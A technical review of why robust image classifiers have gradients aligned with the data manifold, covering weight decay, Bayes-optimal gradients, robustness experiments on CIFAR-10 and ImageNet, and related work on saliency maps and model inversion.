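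A linear model of the two thermometers shows both effects. Suppose it must predict seven times the room temperature. The weights (7, 0), (4, 3) and (3.5, 3.5) all do this perfectly, because both readings always equal the temperature. Their squared lengths are 49, 25 and 24.5. A penalty on length favours (3.5, 3.5), the shortest of all the weight vectors that fit and the only one of these three with no normal part.

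The penalty also shortens the tangent part. If we scale temperature so that its average square is 1 and train with squared error, the best weights add up to 7/(1 + λ/2). With λ = 0.1 the total is 6.67, close to the correct value of 7, but with λ = 2 it is only 3.5. The normal part is zero in both cases, so a weak penalty is enough to make the gradient tangent, and a stronger one only makes the predictions worse.

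In a linear model the gradient is the weight vector, so weight decay penalizes the gradient. Among the loan models that agree with the original on every applicant, the one with the shortest weight vector has weights (0.9, 0.086, 0.034), the same values that tangent projection produces. A model with these weights uses tax, whereas projection assigned importance to tax in a model that ignored it.

Melamed and colleagues prove that in their two-layer networks, weight decay shrinks the normal part of the first-layer weights at the same exponential rate as it shrinks the sum of a classifier's last-layer weight vectors. If the decay is weak, much of the normal part can therefore remain after training.

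They also tested smaller starting weights in three-layer networks trained on MNIST digits confined to a 32-dimensional subspace. When the first layer's weights started smaller, an attacker needed larger changes off the subspace to flip a prediction. The changes needed within the subspace, where the data determine what the network learns, stayed almost the same size.

A gradient penalty can also differ between classifiers whose logits differ only by a common shift. Adding a function g(x) to every logit changes the sum of their squared gradient lengths to Σ‖∇f_i + ∇g‖², which is smallest when ∇g is minus the mean logit gradient, so penalizing this sum favours mean-centred logits. A penalty on the loss gradient is the same for all of these classifiers, because the shift cancels in the loss.

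Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that the argument is informal for deep networks. It assumes that training can change a network's behaviour off the manifold without changing its behaviour on the manifold, but the same weights control both. The argument also treats the data as a continuous surface, whereas a training set is finite. A sufficiently flexible function could classify every training image correctly and have a gradient of zero at each one, which would satisfy the penalty without making the gradient informative. Adversarial training and training with noise are less prone to this problem because they require correct predictions in a neighbourhood of each image.

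### The gradient of the best possible classifier

Srinivas and colleagues also ask what the gradient of an ideal classifier would look like. A Bayes-optimal classifier gives each class its true probability for every input, which it could calculate from the density of each class. If the classes are equally common, the gradient of its log-probability for class i is

∇log p(i | x) = ∇log p(x | i) − Σ_j p(j | x) ∇log p(x | j)

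The paper's proof takes the density gradients on the right to be tangent to the data manifold, so their combination is tangent too.

The proof then separates the signal from the distractor, the part of the image that carries no information about the class. If the distractor contributes the same vector d to every class's density gradient, its total contribution to the ideal gradient is d − Σ_j p(j | x) d, which is zero because the probabilities add to one. A shift shared by all the logits cancels for the same reason. The ideal gradient is therefore confined to the signal, and Srinivas and colleagues hypothesise that gradients look meaningful to people exactly when they are confined in this way.

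One difficulty is that the formula is undefined just off the manifold. No data occur there, so every class has a density of zero and the probabilities are zero divided by zero. Srinivas and colleagues solve this by adding noise to the data, which gives every input a positive density, but the choice of noise affects the gradient. Suppose temperature follows a bell curve centred on 1 in one class and on −1 in the other, both with variance 1. When the thermometers agree, the log-odds are twice the temperature. Away from that line, a very small measurement error leads to different ideal classifiers, depending on which thermometer has it:

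| Thermometer with measurement error | Gradient of the log-odds |
|---|---|
| Second only | (2, 0) |
| First only | (0, 2) |
| Both equally | about (1, 1) |

All three classifiers are ideal for their own noise and agree when the readings match, but only the third has a tangent gradient. The theorem therefore relies on the analyst choosing noise that is equal in all directions.

The definition of the distractor is also too weak for the proof, which needs the distractor to add nothing about the label once the signal is known. The definition requires only that the distractor on its own be unrelated to the label, and a suppressor variable meets this condition. For example, let the label y be 1 or −1, and let x₁ = y + z and x₂ = z + e, where z and e are independent noise with variance 1. Then x₂ is unrelated to the label and counts as a distractor. But x₂ helps to estimate z, so the ideal classifier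 uses it. The classifier's log-odds are 4x₁ − 2x₂, with the gradient (4, −2). In a photograph, the background could similarly reveal the lighting and help a classifier to judge an animal's colour.

Srinivas and colleagues similarly argue that a linear model must give zero weight to an input uncorrelated with the label. This is false in the same example, where the best linear prediction of y from x₁ alone has a mean squared error of 0.5, and adding x₂ with a weight of −1/3 lowers the error to 0.33.

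Some tasks have no distractor. Srinivas and colleagues give as examples ordinary MNIST, where the whole digit is informative, and large datasets with varied classes, where backgrounds also help identify the class. Even an ideal classifier's gradient could not single out a small part of such images.

### Three levels of robustness

To test whether robust networks behave as the theory predicts, Srinivas and colleagues trained ResNet18s on CIFAR-10 with varying strengths of a gradient penalty, a penalty on changes caused by noise, randomised training noise or adversarial images. They used an autoencoder with 128 internal coordinates to find the tangent directions, then measured how much random changes of a fixed size in tangent and normal directions altered the output.

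They also compared each network's gradient with the score, the gradient of the log-density of images, as estimated by a diffusion model. The comparison used LPIPS, a measure of visual similarity based on the activations of another network, AlexNet. All the training methods went through the same three stages as their strength increased:

| Level of robustness | Effect of normal changes | Effect of tangent changes | Accuracy | Similarity to the score |
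|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Large but falling | Steady | High | Low but rising |
| Bayes-aligned | Smaller than that of tangent changes | Roughly steady | Still high | Highest |
| Excessive | Small | Falling | Drops sharply | Falling |

This pattern fits the proposed mechanism well. The normal response fell first, with little effect on accuracy, which dropped sharply only when the tangent response began to fall. On ImageNet, similarity to the score rose with robustness in robust networks that other researchers had already trained. Both accuracy and similarity declined in excessively robust networks trained for the study on ImageNet images reduced to 64 × 64 pixels.

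The middle level still falls short of a gradient that lies mostly along the manifold. There are 128 tangent directions and 2,944 normal ones, so if the gradient pointed in a random direction, the classifier would respond equally to small tangent and normal changes of the same length, yet 96 per cent of the gradient's squared length would be normal. For the tangent part to be longer, the squared response to tangent changes would have to be more than 23 times the squared response to normal changes. A greater response to tangent changes therefore shows only that the gradient is better aligned with the manifold than a random one would be.

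The standard networks responded more to normal changes than to tangent ones. This seems to conflict with Bordt and colleagues' finding that the gradients of standard networks on CIFAR-10 align better than chance, but several differences between the experiments could explain it. Bordt and colleagues used reconstructed photographs and measured exact gradients of logits, while Srinivas and colleagues measured the response to changes of a definite size.

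The term "Bayes-aligned" also goes beyond what the experiment measured, because the ideal classifier for CIFAR-10 is unknown. The score is an imperfect substitute for that classifier's gradient, since it describes the whole image, including any distractor that the gradient would leave out.

Another problem is that, for the main CIFAR-10 results, they compared the score with the sum of the logit gradients of all ten classes. This sum is ten times the gradient of the mean logit, which can be changed to any pattern by adding the same function of the input to every logit, without changing any predictions. They found the same overall trend using the logit of one class, but such a shift can change its gradient too. The theorem is about log-probabilities, so comparing the gradients of log-probabilities with the difference between two scores would have tested it more directly.

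Their last experiment used MNIST digits with a letter "A" placed randomly above or below the digit. They added noise to either the digit or the letter. A standard network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than on the digit, and the difference was much greater for a robust network. The researchers take this as evidence that robust gradients follow the signal and not the data as a whole. But the letter always has the same shape, so changing its pixels also moves the image off the data manifold, and the result fits both explanations. An experiment with a distractor that varied realistically from image to image could distinguish between them.

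### Following the gradient to a picture

Researchers call the gradients of robust networks perceptually aligned, but the term has more than one sense. It can mean that a map of the gradient highlights the parts of an image that people consider relevant. It can also mean that repeatedly changing an image along the gradient for a class makes the image look like that class. In a standard network, the same procedure mostly adds what looks like noise.

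Researchers first noticed the second property in adversarially trained networks. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, also found it in networks made robust by randomised smoothing, which averages a network's predictions over many noisy copies of the input. They used a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and estimated each gradient from 20 noisy copies. The pictures resembled the target classes but often lacked overall coherence. For example, one picture of a solar dish showed several overlapping dishes. More noise tended to produce a single object, while less noise tended to scatter features across the image.

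Kaur and colleagues did not identify the cause, but the finding rules out an explanation that depends on adversarial training alone. It fits the idea of Srinivas and colleagues that any method which reduces sensitivity in all directions will mainly affect those normal to the data. The pictures looked better when the procedure raised the average logit of the target class than when it lowered the cross-entropy loss, so some of their quality may come from the part of the logit gradient that does not affect predictions.

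Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, reversed the question. They trained networks on ordinary images with an extra term that rewarded each class's logit gradient for pointing in a chosen direction. Their best targets came from a diffusion model, as the difference between the score for a class and the score for images in general. By Bayes' rule, this difference is the gradient of the log-probability of the class. They then attacked the networks with changes of length up to 0.5. The table gives accuracy in per cent on clean and attacked images for ResNet-18s:

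| Dataset | Standard training | Gradients matched to a diffusion model | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.61 / 0 | 78.56 / 55.39 | 86.79 / 60.82 |
| STL | 82.60 / 0 | 74.79 / 65.96 | 54.99 / 46.04 |
| CIFAR-100 | 74.36 / 0 | 55.94 / 29.25 | 58.05 / 30.51 |

Training for aligned gradients made the networks robust without any adversarial images. It worked particularly well on STL, whose 5,000 training images are too few for adversarial training to work well. Giving the gradient term more weight made the gradients look better and the networks more robust.

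Much cruder targets also helped. On CIFAR-10, Ganz and colleagues chose one arbitrary training picture r_i for each class and trained the class's gradient to point from the current image x towards that picture. Accuracy under attack rose from 0 to 46.63 per cent. The logits f_i = r_i·x − ½‖x‖² have the target gradients r_i − x. Their second term is the same for every class, so the predictions depend only on the linear terms r_i·x. Part of the gain in robustness may therefore come from pushing the network towards a simpler function, whether or not the target gradient describes the class well.

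Training with the diffusion targets reduced accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images by 15 percentage points, so it changed the network's predictions as well as its gradients. Ganz and colleagues judged the alignment by eye, and they note that countless other gradients would look equally good.

### Appearance, privacy and faithfulness

Later work confirms that robust training changes how saliency maps look, but is less clear about whether it makes them more reliable. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi found in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) that adversarial training concentrated the gradient on fewer pixels and made it steadier when they added noise to the image. On CIFAR-10, their index of concentration rose from 0.49 to 0.68, while accuracy fell from 90.9 to 80.5 per cent.

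Another measure, the ratio of changes in the map to changes in the logits, became slightly worse, rising from 2.33 to 2.55. A robust network's logits change less by design, so this ratio can rise even if the map is no less stable. Blurring the network's internal activations during training lowered the ratio only to 2.54 on CIFAR-10, though the improvement was larger on pictures of clothing. In a study, 65 participants rated the maps from the blurred networks as more sufficient and trustworthy. Because people's ratings cannot show what a network used, Bhusal and colleagues measured faithfulness separately with a pixel-removal test.

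*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that robust networks have learned the shape of the data. It compares the main directions of variation in natural images with those in the much larger set of inputs that a network recognises as a class. The overlap was no better than chance in standard networks and only slightly better in the most robust ones. Bordt and colleagues measured gradients at realistic images, so this result is compatible with theirs, but it suggests that the alignment may not extend far from such images.

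Aligned gradients can also make a network leak information about its training data. *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* added a training term that directly rewards input gradients for lying along an estimated tangent space. Networks with better-aligned loss gradients were more vulnerable to attacks that aim to reconstruct typical training images. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) likewise reports that the gradients used in such attacks generally had more recognisable structure in more robust networks.

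*Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) uses this alignment to find realistic changes to an image that would alter a classifier's decision. It measures the size of each change with an adversarially trained network, so the resulting paths favour directions that the robust network uses internally. If the classifier being explained is a different network, a path may look convincing because of the robust network rather than the classifier.

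The same difficulty arises when someone trains a robust network to explain a standard one. The two CIFAR-10 networks of Ganz and colleagues, one standard and one adversarially trained, differed in accuracy by 6.8 percentage points, so they must have disagreed on at least 6.8 per cent of the test images. Even when two such networks agree on an image, they may rely on different features.
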